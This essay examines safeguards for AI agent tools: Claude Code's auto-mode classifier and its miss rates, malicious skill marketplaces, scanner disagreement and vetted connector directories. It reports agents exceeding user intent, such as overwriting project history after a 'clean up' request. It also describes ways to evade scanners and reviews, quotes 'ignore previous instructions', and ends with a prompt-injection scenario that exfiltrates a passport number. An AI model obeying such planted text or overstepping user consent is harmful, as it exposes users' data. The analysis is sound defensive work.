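A host can use a second language model to check each call instead of asking the user. Claude Code began doing this by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In Anthropic's study, the second model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. If it blocks a call, the agent looks for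 a safer way to do the task, and after several blocks the user has to step in.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, an early version of the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, which is far less disruptive than prompting for most harmless tools. But the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

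Anthropic says someone who carefully checks every action may be worse off with the classifier, and it still recommends human review for risky changes to important systems. That seems right, although the testers' results suggest that few people check so carefully.

Outside tests give mixed evidence that the classifier works. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with dangerous actions designed to slip through. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12 percent to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. In another company's test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier switched on. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

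A classifier probably works less well on a stranger's tool than on an ordinary command. It can read a command to delete a folder, but when the agent calls a tool named `tidy_notes`, it sees the name and the inputs, not the code that runs on the server. So a classifier can catch an agent misusing a tool that does what it claims to do, but it leaves much of the data gap about an unlabeled tool unfilled.

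Still, a classifier moves the work of checking from the user to the host's developer, who can measure the errors and correct them for everyone at once. The developer may also pay to run the classifier. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for this when it announced the new default.

### Sandboxes in place of prompts

A sandbox limits the damage from a false label or an inattentive user. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and a tool that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval designs, says that approving calls automatically inside a sandbox works only if someone has set the sandbox up correctly.

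A sandbox may also change what people are willing to approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that decisions about permissions depended partly on the environment the agent was running in, and that people were generally more comfortable with limited, low-risk access. Approving more inside a sandbox is sensible if the sandbox really isolates the agent, but a user who can't tell what a command does may not be able to tell what a sandbox blocks either.

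Sandboxes also offer less protection against remote tools, which are becoming more common. By August 2026, about half of the servers in the registry were available only remotely, according to Afsar. A sandbox on the user's laptop can block a remote email tool completely or let the agent connect to it. Once the agent is connected, the sandbox can't restore a message the tool deletes from the mail server or recall one it sends.

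## Open skill marketplaces: tools available until reviewed

Most hosts trust whatever the user installs, so safety depends largely on where people get their tools. OpenClaw is an agent with broad access to its user's files, accounts and command line. ClawHub, the public marketplace where OpenClaw users find skills, let almost anyone publish, and some of the early publishers were thieves. The number of skills grew about 24-fold in four months.

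### Publishing a skill in early 2026

To publish a skill on ClawHub, an author uploads a folder with a file of instructions and any scripts the agent may need. Under ClawHub's early rules, the author needed only an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nobody had to read the skill before other people installed it.

According to OpenSourceMalware, attackers published 28 malicious skills between January 27 and 29, 2026, and a much larger batch between January 31 and February 2. The security software company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched with help from his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. Koi identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

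A typical malicious skill was presented as a tool for summarizing YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions listed another program to install first, under "Prerequisites". On Windows, this program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a command that downloaded a program for stealing saved passwords, wallets and files. The skill could therefore deliver malware without containing any. Another 29 skills had names like "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software.

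Some of the other malicious skills were harder to spot. Two searched a betting market as advertised, but also gave an attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A supposed weather tool sent the file with the agent's credentials to an outside website.

### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub first responded by adding a button for reporting skills, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). But users can report only what they notice, and people who write password stealers try to hide them.

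Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would scan every skill. ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each skill's folder and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no earlier analysis, ClawHub uploads the folder, and a language model examines what the code and instructions do. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model classifies as benign and blocks downloads of those it classifies as malicious. Suspicious skills stay available with a warning. ClawHub rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and expected some false alarms.

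By November 2026, ClawHub was using two other outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G. Its own system, ClawScan, uses their findings as evidence and checks whether a skill's powers are disclosed and fit its purpose. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the possible results, including "Pass", "Review", "Warn" and "Malicious". Only "Malicious" comes with an instruction not to install the skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that ClawHub can hide listings and ban publishers, in some cases automatically after a warning, and that publishers can appeal.

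ClawHub checks far more than it did at first, but in doubtful cases it still mostly allows the skill by default. The burden of persuasion falls on whoever thinks a skill is harmful.

As an exception, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, which A.I.G can't inspect, until Tencent fixes the problem. An earlier case shows why this is sensible. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called omnicogg with a malicious command at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files. In mid-May VirusTotal still returned a clean verdict on omnicogg, and people could still download it, although another company had publicly exposed it in March. If a marketplace treats a file its scanner can't read as though it had been found safe, it gives authors a reason to make their files unreadable.

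### The official MCP registry

The MCP Registry, the official registry of MCP servers, has even less moderation. Its maintainers tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but leave up buggy servers and those with security vulnerabilities. A `delete_file` server could stay listed even if it had a flaw that let strangers choose which files to delete.

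The registry checks who owns a name but leaves code scanning to the public code libraries where authors store their packages, and to other directories that copy its list and may add their own checks (Model Context Protocol). Someone who finds a malicious server should report it to the code library first and then to the registry (Model Context Protocol).

This division of labor is reasonable for a small volunteer project, provided somebody does the checking. But about half of the servers in the registry are remote-only and may have no package in a code library to scan. Any check on those servers has to come from another directory or from the host.

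### Counting malicious skills

Published counts of malicious skills range from a few hundred to several thousand, partly because they cover different marketplaces and partly because "malicious" has no fixed meaning. Koi counted skills that installed malware, opened a backdoor or stole credentials. Unit 42 also counted a financial-advice skill that steered users to products through links that earned its author a commission. ClawHub itself classified as malicious a skill that openly promoted ways around websites' bot detection, even though the person installing it might not have been the victim.

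JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel. JFrog filtered out many false alarms but doesn't say how many skills it examined. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, describes a much larger search by the antivirus company ESET. In the first half of 2026, the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000.

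Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* investigates a credential-stealing campaign on skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the same researchers found "dozens" of other malicious or dangerous skills. According to TechInformed, the security company Snyk looked for skills that exposed passwords and similar secrets, which is usually a sign of carelessness rather than malice.

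*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, contains the only count here from a marketplace operator.

| Who counted | Skills examined | What counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub, early February | Malware, backdoors and theft of credentials | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | Over 10,700 on ClawHub, by February 16 | The same | 824 (up to 7.7%) |
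| Snyk, as reported by TechInformed | 3,984 on ClawHub, February | Flaws that expose credentials | 283 (7.1%) |
| JFrog | ClawHub and skills.sh, early 2026, total not given | Malicious content with a critical impact | 969 |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, May 31 | ClawHub's verdict of "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |
| ESET, as reported by Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories, first half of 2026 | Skills that ESET blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
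| Zenity Labs, as reported by TechRadar | skills.sh, summer 2026, total not given | Malicious or dangerous behavior | "Dozens" beyond the main campaign |

Koi, Snyk, JFrog, ESET and Zenity all sell security products, so they benefit from alarming numbers, while OpenClaw benefits from reassuring ones. Such interests can affect where a company looks and how broadly it defines the problem. This doesn't mean that any of them invented findings, and Koi published the names of all 341 skills so that others could check.

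The fall in ClawHub's share of bad skills from 11.9 percent to 0.3 percent is probably partly real, because the marketplace removed many bad skills and added tens of thousands of others. The fall also reflects different counting methods. Koi's count of 824 may include skills that ClawHub had already removed, while the count of 206 covers only skills still public on one day. ClawHub's scanners also missed some bad skills, including the five that Unit 42 found between February and May.

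In the earlier `delete_file` example, a user should block an unlabeled tool if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Koi's figures are well above that threshold, and ClawHub's later figure is below it. None of these figures gives a particular user's risk, because users don't pick skills at random. Someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool in February faced a higher risk than average, because 111 of the 341 malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools.

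### Downloads and victims

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people harmed. The largest number available comes from the skills.sh campaign, in which a family of malicious skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people were affected, although the TechRadar headline uses the word "victims".

The attack probably affected far fewer than 1.7 million people. The directory counts installs rather than people, and the total combines several skills that referred to one another. Some installs happened before the attacker added anything harmful. Even afterward, installing a skill did not by itself steal anything, because the malicious command was in a setup guide that the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, the AI tool the attacker was imitating.

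Download counts have a similar problem because, as JFrog points out, a company's automated systems can fetch the same package thousands of times a day. Rotifer, a small company with its own scanner, reports that ClawHub delisted its most popular skill after 311,000 downloads, but that alone doesn't show how many people used it or whether it harmed any of them.

The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of harm. JFrog describes an attack on npm, a library of JavaScript code, in which eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets. Another npm campaign published around 80,000 packages that had no direct effect on users. If skills are similar, one bad skill with many users could do more harm than all 335 in the campaign Koi found.

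The harm to an individual can still be serious. The program in the skills.sh campaign looked for more than 100 kinds of files, including those that hold cloud passwords and the keys that programmers use to publish software. An attacker with those keys could also harm people who had never installed a skill. A victim who finds money missing months later may be unable to connect the loss to a skill, so the lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there were few.

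### Three scanners that rarely agree

A marketplace might leave the decision to scanners. Koc and colleagues compared three of them on the 67,453 skills public on ClawHub on May 31. One, VirusTotal, combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs and services that rate websites. A second searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. The third, SkillSpector, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

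Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace. Of those, 82 percent were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three. Even the two scanners that agreed most often both flagged only about 10 percent of the skills that either flagged, which is little better than chance.

The scanners' results differ mainly because they detect different things. VirusTotal is good at recognizing known malware in files. SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent a lot of power, which many useful skills contain. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because it disclosed what it did.

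Koc and colleagues also report how often each scanner flagged the skills that ClawHub eventually judged clean, suspicious or malicious. These rates show what would happen if ClawHub automatically blocked flagged skills.

| Block a skill if it is flagged by | Skills blocked | "Clean" skills blocked | "Malicious" skills let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,847 | 56 of 206 |
| The pattern scanner | 4,434 | 1,355 | 180 of 206 |
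| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 13,633 | 192 of 206 |
| Any of the three | 35,600 | 15,273 | 50 of 206 |
| All three | 468 | Not reported | At least 192 of 206 |

Blocking every skill that any of the three scanners flags would remove more than a third of the clean skills and still let through about a quarter of the malicious ones, which ClawHub had judged malicious on other evidence, such as where they came from. Blocking only the skills that all three flag would leave nearly everything available, including almost all of the malicious skills. Blocking whatever VirusTotal flags looks like the best of these rules, but VirusTotal flagged only 13 percent of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub considered suspicious.

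The table has a serious weakness, because nobody knows which skills were really malicious. A language model that could see the scanners' results made almost all of ClawHub's decisions, and it may have missed some of the same harmful skills they did. The figures for disagreement between scanners are more reliable because they don't depend on the model being right.

Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should combine several kinds of evidence rather than let one scanner decide what to allow or block. Their data support this conclusion, though it also suits the interests of the operator of one scanning system and the maker of another. A marketplace must still decide what to do with a skill when the evidence is mixed. ClawHub judged 38 percent of its skills suspicious, so its rule for doubtful cases affects far more skills than its rule for malicious ones.

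### False alarms on ordinary skills

A small test by one company, Workloft, shows what automatic blocking would be like for an ordinary user. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026) describes running SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Workloft already used 46 of them, and the other 61 came from a plugin catalog and were not installed. The test used only SkillSpector's fixed rules, not its language model.

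The scanner produced 276 warnings of high or critical severity, not counting thousands from one rule that flagged ordinary code libraries. Workloft's reviewers read all 276, found nothing malicious, and judged 269 (97.5 percent) to be false alarms. Some of the flagged text was protective. One skill, for example, quoted "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent not to obey that phrase. Blocking every item with a high or critical warning would have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless items.

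The same rule blocked 9 of 10 malicious skills that Workloft wrote as a test. SkillSpector's default passing score would have let 4 of the 10 through. Real attackers can test their skills against the scanner before publishing, so the rule would probably block fewer than 9 in 10 of theirs.

If these rates held for 1,000 skills, of which 3 were malicious, as in ClawHub's own count, the rule would block about 382 harmless skills and 2.7 malicious ones. Only about 1 in 140 blocked skills would be malicious, and a user who noticed this would have good reason to start ignoring the warnings. Workloft's policy is to have a person look at each blocked skill before rejecting it.

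### What openness made possible

ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills in early February to more than 10,700 by February 16 and 67,453 by the end of May. Growth this fast would have been difficult if someone had to approve each skill first. The count doesn't measure the skills' value, because some are near copies and others may have no users.

Between February 16 and May 31, ClawHub gained about 546 skills a day. At half an hour per review, it would have needed 34 people working eight hours every day, not counting updates. Using a scanner like Workloft's and reviewing only the skills it flagged might have reduced that to 13 people, though some harmful skills would have been missed. That is a lot of staff for a free marketplace, but not an impossible number. Koi thinks manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills, which seems true for a few volunteers but less so for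 a large company.

Openness also let people publish tools that a stricter store might have refused. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that gives an agent access to a user's health data, and the one that copies meeting notes through an existing login. A store that required permission from the company behind each service might have kept both out, even if some users wanted them. Another skill they describe, a remote control for Roku televisions, was written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. A store that relied on the author's reputation might have admitted it, but ClawHub classified it as suspicious because it could accept commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

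### What happens after removal

In the skills.sh campaign, detection took much longer than removal. The attacker's copies of Paperclip's skills appeared in the directory on July 5 and were still harmless, so a check before listing would have passed them. The attacker added malicious instructions on July 11, and the skills were on the directory's trending list the same day. Zenity Labs came across them on August 1 while looking for examples for a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of its report. The skills had been harmful for 22 days, so even instant removal after the report would have made little difference.

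The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. PyPI is also open to almost anyone, so an open marketplace doesn't have to be this slow to detect an attack. Having many people and companies routinely check new uploads helps. But people or automated systems kept downloading both packages until July 26, nearly two weeks after researchers spotted the first.

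Copies of a malicious skill can remain available after a marketplace removes its listing. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that when ClawHub took down a fake "clawhub" skill on February 3, a variant was still available and had nearly 100 installs. A copy of a malicious skill with the same name was still listed on skills.sh (2026) in late March, with a critical-risk warning. The MCP registry marks removed servers as "deleted" but usually keeps their descriptions available to other directories, whose operators can decide whether to drop them (MCP Registry).

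People who have already installed a malicious skill must delete it themselves. Deleting it may not be enough, because some early ClawHub skills set up a scheduled task that kept running after the skill was gone. Users also need to change any passwords the attacker may have copied, but they can do that only if they hear about the attack. Koi offers a free skill that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but users have to find it and decide to trust it, and Koi had found fake security scanners on ClawHub by mid-February.

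## Vetted directories: tools blocked until reviewed

The operator of a vetted directory checks each tool before listing it, whereas on ClawHub a malicious skill could spread until someone noticed it. Anthropic runs a vetted directory for its assistant Claude, and OpenAI runs one for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Microsoft is building similar controls into Windows that hide a tool from agents unless it meets certain requirements.

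These rules only decide what appears in the directory, so a refused tool is harder to find but people can still use it. A Claude user who has a server's web address can add the server as a "custom connector", which Anthropic doesn't review. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a bypass policy that lets developers run servers that fail some of the Windows checks.

### What an author has to show

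Anthropic calls a listed MCP server a connector, and anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit one. The author supplies documentation, a privacy policy and a support contact, accepts seven policy statements, and confirms that they have run every tool (Anthropic). The server must use the author's own service or one whose owner has given permission. Tool descriptions must match what the tools do and can't contain hidden instructions to the model. Anthropic also bans connectors that transfer money or serve advertisements.

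Anthropic rejects tools that mix safe and unsafe operations, which no label could describe accurately. For example, if a `manage_files` tool either lists or deletes files depending on a setting, its author has to split it into one tool that lists files and another that deletes them.

Anthropic then scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. For many connectors, default-deny therefore means only that they had to pass an automated scan. If a connector seems highly useful, Anthropic may give it a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers test each tool. Authors can't apply for this review, and Anthropic says even a Verified label "isn't a security audit".

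OpenAI requires more before it lists what it calls a plugin. The author must verify a personal or business identity, and OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists publishing under an unverified name as a ground for rejection. For a plugin with an MCP server, the author must also prove control of the server's domain by posting a code there. The author must then submit a video and eight test cases, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. The plugin should do what the user wants in five cases but not in the other three. For example, a note-search plugin should not try to carry out the request "Transfer $100 to another account."

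OpenAI also rejects a plugin if its tools return types of personal data that the plugin's privacy policy doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins from collecting passwords, government identity numbers, payment card data or protected health information.

Each Windows computer has a registry of the servers that agents can discover. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists five conditions a server must meet to be included: signed code, a package identity, declared privileges, security testing of its interfaces, and tool definitions that don't change while it runs. Signing shows who published the code and lets Microsoft revoke it.

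Windows also runs qualifying servers in a sandbox, under a separate account that can't open the user's files without permission. However, Windows applies that permission to the host application and so to every server the host uses. If a user lets a photo organizer read the Pictures folder, a weather server in the same host can read it too. Servers in the sandbox can also reach the internet. Microsoft's documentation describes the system as a preview that may change.

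### Missing labels and false ones

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required labels | A title, and either "read-only" or "destructive" | "Read-only", "destructive" and "open to outside systems", each set to true or false | No MCP labels among the published conditions, but a declared list of tools and privileges |
| If they are missing | Rejection | Rejection or a blocked submission | Does not apply |
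| Who checks the tools | An automated scan, and reviewers for Verified connectors | Automated checks and reviewers | Windows compares the declared tools with those the server offers |

In Claude, a tool labeled read-only can run without an approval prompt, while one labeled destructive always triggers a prompt (Anthropic). A dishonest author therefore gains more from mislabeling a tool in Claude than in the many hosts that ignore labels.

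According to Anthropic, missing labels once caused 30 percent of the directory's rejections, more than any other problem. Authors can get listed by adding the labels, so the rule works as an information-forcing default, meaning it pushes them to disclose information about their tools. The open MCP registry has no such default. The rule improves safety only to the extent that someone checks that the labels are true.

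Anthropic doesn't explain how its scan would detect a false label. OpenAI lists labels that don't match a tool's behavior as a common reason for rejection, and its automated checks can also flag them. An automated check can catch a tool named `delete_file` with a read-only label. If the name and description are false too, the check has much less evidence to use, because a remote server's code stays on the author's computers. A reviewer can call the tool in a test account and see whether it deletes anything. That should catch most honest mistakes, but it would miss a tool that behaves well only during the test.

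### Attested admission

A company may want its own rules about servers, regardless of what the public directories list. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to apply such rules without changing MCP's messages. The project began when Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without getting access to every tool Google might offer, including any that delete mail.

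Suppose a hospital wants its agent to search appointment records through an outside server.

1. The server publishes a short signed file at a standard web address. The file identifies the server and its publisher, and gives a clearance, which is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so any later edit to the file makes the signature invalid.
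2. The hospital's host application has a list of signers it accepts and the levels each may vouch for. This list is the trust root. The hospital sets it in advance and the host locks it at startup, so neither a server nor a misled model can add a signer.
3. The host fetches the file and checks the signer, the signature and the clearance. If the records are protected health information, at level 2, and the server has clearance only for internal data, at level 1, the host refuses to connect.
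4. The host also has a closed list of permitted tools for each server. If the list contains only `search_appointments`, the host blocks a call to `cancel_all_appointments` before sending anything, even if the server offers that tool.
5. The host logs every decision. Each log entry depends mathematically on the one before it, so an auditor can tell if someone has removed or backdated an entry.

Metere had a language model invent 27,025 tool names to get past the closed list, some with look-alike letters, and forge 14,378 clearance files. The host refused them all. This shows that the software works as designed, but the result was almost inevitable because the list accepts only exact names and the model had no signer's key. A smaller set of attacks was more informative because it revealed that someone could reuse a valid file at a different web address. Metere then added a check that lets the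 signer tie a file to particular addresses.

This system lets the hospital prove who vouched for the server and for what level of data, but not that the server is harmless. Metere acknowledges that an admitted server could still misuse its permitted tools, for example by copying the appointment records it searches. The proposal doesn't specify what a signer must test. The file has an optional field where the signer can write "tested", but the host doesn't require it. The signer may be the server's own publisher, if the hospital has put that publisher in its trust root.

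Few outsiders publish these files yet. Google doesn't, so in the Gmail case the host skips the clearance check and relies on a signed connector that comes with Enclawed's software. The stricter version of the software refuses servers that fail a check, while the open version gives a warning but lets the host proceed. For now, the closed tool list is probably the most useful part, because a company can write one without help from the server's author.

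### What vetting costs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its rejection rate, its typical review time, or the number of harmless tools it has turned away. OpenAI declines to give estimates or speed up a review on request, and Anthropic says only that human review times vary with the queue. The 30 percent figure doesn't show Anthropic's rejection rate, because it would be the same whether the company had rejected 50 submissions or 5,000.

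Developers' accounts of review are anecdotal. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes being rejected several times over test cases that worked when the developer ran them, and finding no sign in the server's logs that anyone had tested it. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), another developer had written the labels but couldn't get past the label check until they changed the server's code. Developers whose reviews go smoothly have little reason to post about them, so these complaints can't show how common such problems are.

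The rules seem to burden small developers most. A software company already has a privacy policy, a web domain and someone to answer support requests. A student who builds a note-search tool in a weekend may have none of these, and for OpenAI would also need to prepare a demo account, the eight test cases and a video. Listing with Anthropic is free apart from the paid Claude plan, so for most small developers the burden is mainly the time it takes.

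Some good tools can't get into a vetted directory, no matter how much time their authors spend. OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. This rule keeps out impostors, such as a fake Slack connector, but it also keeps out connectors that honest volunteers build for companies that never made their own.

DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Anthropic's directory on June 19. The official MCP registry had at least 16,548 servers that summer, about 45 times as many. Vetting explains only part of this gap, since many server authors never applied and about half of the local servers in the earlier random sample wouldn't start. The directory may also have grown substantially since June.

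Being left out of a directory can be expensive for a tool's author, even though people can still add the tool by hand. In *Manufact is now a Claude connector*, Zullo reports that his company's signups rose more than tenfold in the days after Anthropic listed its connector. This was one company's launch, and the increase may not have lasted, but even a small fraction of it would matter to a small business.

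### Approval today, different code tomorrow

Suppose an author submits a tool called `search_files`, labeled read-only. A reviewer tries it and finds that it only searches. A week later, the author changes the code on the server so that the tool also deletes the files it finds. The name, description and label stay the same, so Claude can keep running it without a permission prompt.

The main weakness of vetted directories is that approval applies only to the tool as it was on the day of the review. In the skills.sh campaign, attackers exploited a similar gap: they published harmless skills and added malicious instructions six days later. The firm AIR demonstrated the problem in June 2026.

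Anthropic lets authors change a listed server's tools without resubmitting them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic has since removed that phrase and says it conducts ongoing reviews, but it doesn't say how often. A reviewer has to approve changes to the tool names on a connector's listing page, but not changes to the tools themselves.

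OpenAI scans each listed server daily. If a server's author adds a `delete_file` tool, users don't get it until it passes automated checks. If the author changes an existing tool's description or labels, the old definition stays in place until the new one passes. But OpenAI keeps a copy of only the definition, so a change to the server's code takes effect immediately. In the `search_files` example, the scan would find nothing wrong because the old and new definitions are identical.

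#### Fixed versions

For software that people download, a directory can approve one exact copy and record its digital fingerprint. A changed copy has a different fingerprint, so the host can refuse it. Anthropic does something similar for plugins, packages that can include skills and servers. It scans each new version and keeps offering the last published one if the new one fails. This protection can fail too, as a flaw in plugin pinning (holding a plugin to a chosen version) showed in September 2026.

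On Windows, an MCP server can no longer run in the default mode if the tools it offers don't exactly match those its author declared, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*.

Locking users to an approved version can also leave them with an old security flaw while the repair waits for approval. It does little for a remote server, because the author can replace the code without sending users a new copy. A directory could solve that by running the code itself, but this would be expensive, and many companies would refuse to hand over the code behind their services.

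#### Re-review and expiry

Reviewing every change is practical for a small directory. If each of 369 connectors changed once every two weeks, reviewers would get about 26 changes a day. At half an hour each, that is 13 hours a day, or fewer than two people working eight hours every day. At the same rate, reviewing the registry's 24,135 servers would take about 108 people. Reviewers could save time by concentrating on changes that give a tool more power, such as adding the ability to delete to a read-only tool. But an author who changes the code secretly won't trigger a review.

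An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unchecked. If approvals last 90 days and a harmful change comes at a random time, it will run for 45 days on average before the next review, unless someone notices it sooner. A shorter period would reduce that time but give honest authors more paperwork. Expiry would also remove tools that their authors have abandoned, much as the ten-year limit once proposed for REACH registrations would have removed neglected dossiers.

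Metere's system lets a signer's key expire, but the clearance file has no expiry date, and a compromised key can't be revoked online. Metere lists both fixes as future work. The paper also suggests pairing admission with a monitor that records each tool's definition when the host first receives it and checks for later changes. Like OpenAI's daily scan, this would detect a new label or input but could miss changed code behind the same definition.

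### Gatekeepers with products of their own

The companies that run these directories also compete with some of the tools they review. Windows comes with its own connector for managing files (Microsoft), so an outside developer of a file tool has to meet conditions set by a rival. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions that are "not natively supported" by its own products. That spares users from sorting through near copies of built-in features, but it could also keep out a plugin that works better than the built-in feature.

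Some of the rules have little to do with safety. OpenAI lets plugins sell physical goods but not digital subscriptions. Preventing fraud doesn't fully explain this rule, since a dishonest seller can fail to deliver either one. OpenAI also chooses which plugins appear on the directory's main pages, and developers can't ask to be included. It can remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", although developers can appeal to OpenAI itself.

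Anthropic has made more explicit promises of neutrality. It says that it charges no listing fee, uses one review process for everyone and doesn't recommend one connector over another. It also says it makes rare exceptions to its directory terms for strategic partners. Connectors are ranked by how many accounts contact them (Anthropic). This makes favoritism harder than if an editor chose the order, but it also makes it harder for a new connector to catch up.

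Operators can reply that they have the most to lose from a bad decision. If a listed connector steals someone's files, the victim will probably blame Claude or ChatGPT before blaming a developer they have never heard of. That risk of blame is a good reason to expect operators to care about malware, at least when people can trace the theft to the connector. Operators also have more money and staff for checking tools than most users do.

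An operator's concern for its reputation is a much weaker reason to expect it to treat harmless tools fairly than to expect it to block harmful ones. Few users will hear of a useful connector that the operator refused, so this concern may make the operator too strict. It also does nothing to stop the operator from favoring its own products. Operators could make their fairness easier to judge by publishing rejection rates and review times, holding their own connectors to the same rules, and letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

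## Where agent tools differ from chemicals, and who can supply the proof

Agent tools are cheaper to test than chemicals and easier to confine, but they are more likely to come from someone who wants to do harm. These differences don't all support the same default for who must show that a tool is safe.

### Six differences

A repeated-dose study in rats lasts at least 28 days, while a tester can run `delete_file` in a folder of dummy files and list everything it touched within minutes. This favors default-deny, because users lose little while they wait and fewer authors give up because they can't afford the proof. But testing the tool reveals little about the agent. Errico and colleagues point out that reviewers of ordinary software can trace the paths a program may take. Nobody can list in advance which tools an agent will call, because that depends on the task and on what the agent reads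 along the way.

Harm from a tool also tends to appear sooner. If a calendar tool books meetings on the wrong day, users notice within a week, and a marketplace can remove the tool before it affects many more people. This favors default-allow. Data theft is an exception. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly gave attackers a copy of every message its users sent. A user whose emails arrive as usual has no reason to suspect anything.

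Whether anyone can reverse the harm depends on the action. A text editor that keeps old versions is a good candidate for default-allow, since the user can restore a paragraph the agent ruined. An email tool is a better candidate for default-deny, because nobody can unsend a confidential attachment. Chemicals also vary, from phthalates, which soon leave the body, to PFOA, which persists.

Hostile authors are a strong reason for default-deny. A chemical company may hide a bad test result, but it hardly ever sells a solvent to poison the buyer. The fake cryptocurrency trackers on ClawHub existed only to steal. For tools, then, the proof has to come from someone other than the author. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code libraries npm and PyPI started out very open, until malicious packages forced them to adopt stronger signing and checks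 on publishers.

A molecule stays the same after a company registers it, so a single approval is more useful for a chemical than for a tool whose code can change. For software on the user's own machine, this favors blocking every new version by default, such as an updated `delete_file`, until it is approved. For a remote tool, the host has to limit what it can access instead.

The best argument for allowing agent tools by default is that a host can confine them. It can run an image converter with access to one folder and no network, so that even a malicious converter can do little more than spoil the images. Nobody can separate a paint stripper so completely from the person using it. But a sandbox has to surround the place where the harm happens. Errico and colleagues cite a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management software company. The bug exposed data across customers' accounts,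 and a sandbox on a customer's laptop wouldn't have helped because the leak was in Asana's own system.

### Three harmless tools

Suppose a user installs three tools from three honest authors. `search_notes` searches the user's private notes, `read_page` opens web pages, and `send_email` sends messages. The user asks the agent to compare some hotels.

1. The agent opens a hotel's page with `read_page`. An attacker has posted a review there telling AI agents to look up the guest's passport number and email it to a "verification" address.
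2. The model can't reliably distinguish these instructions from the user's, so it calls `search_notes` and finds the number.
3. The model calls `send_email`, and the attacker receives the number.

Every tool did what its author promised. The attack requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". According to the Model Context Protocol blog, researchers have demonstrated a similar attack using a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

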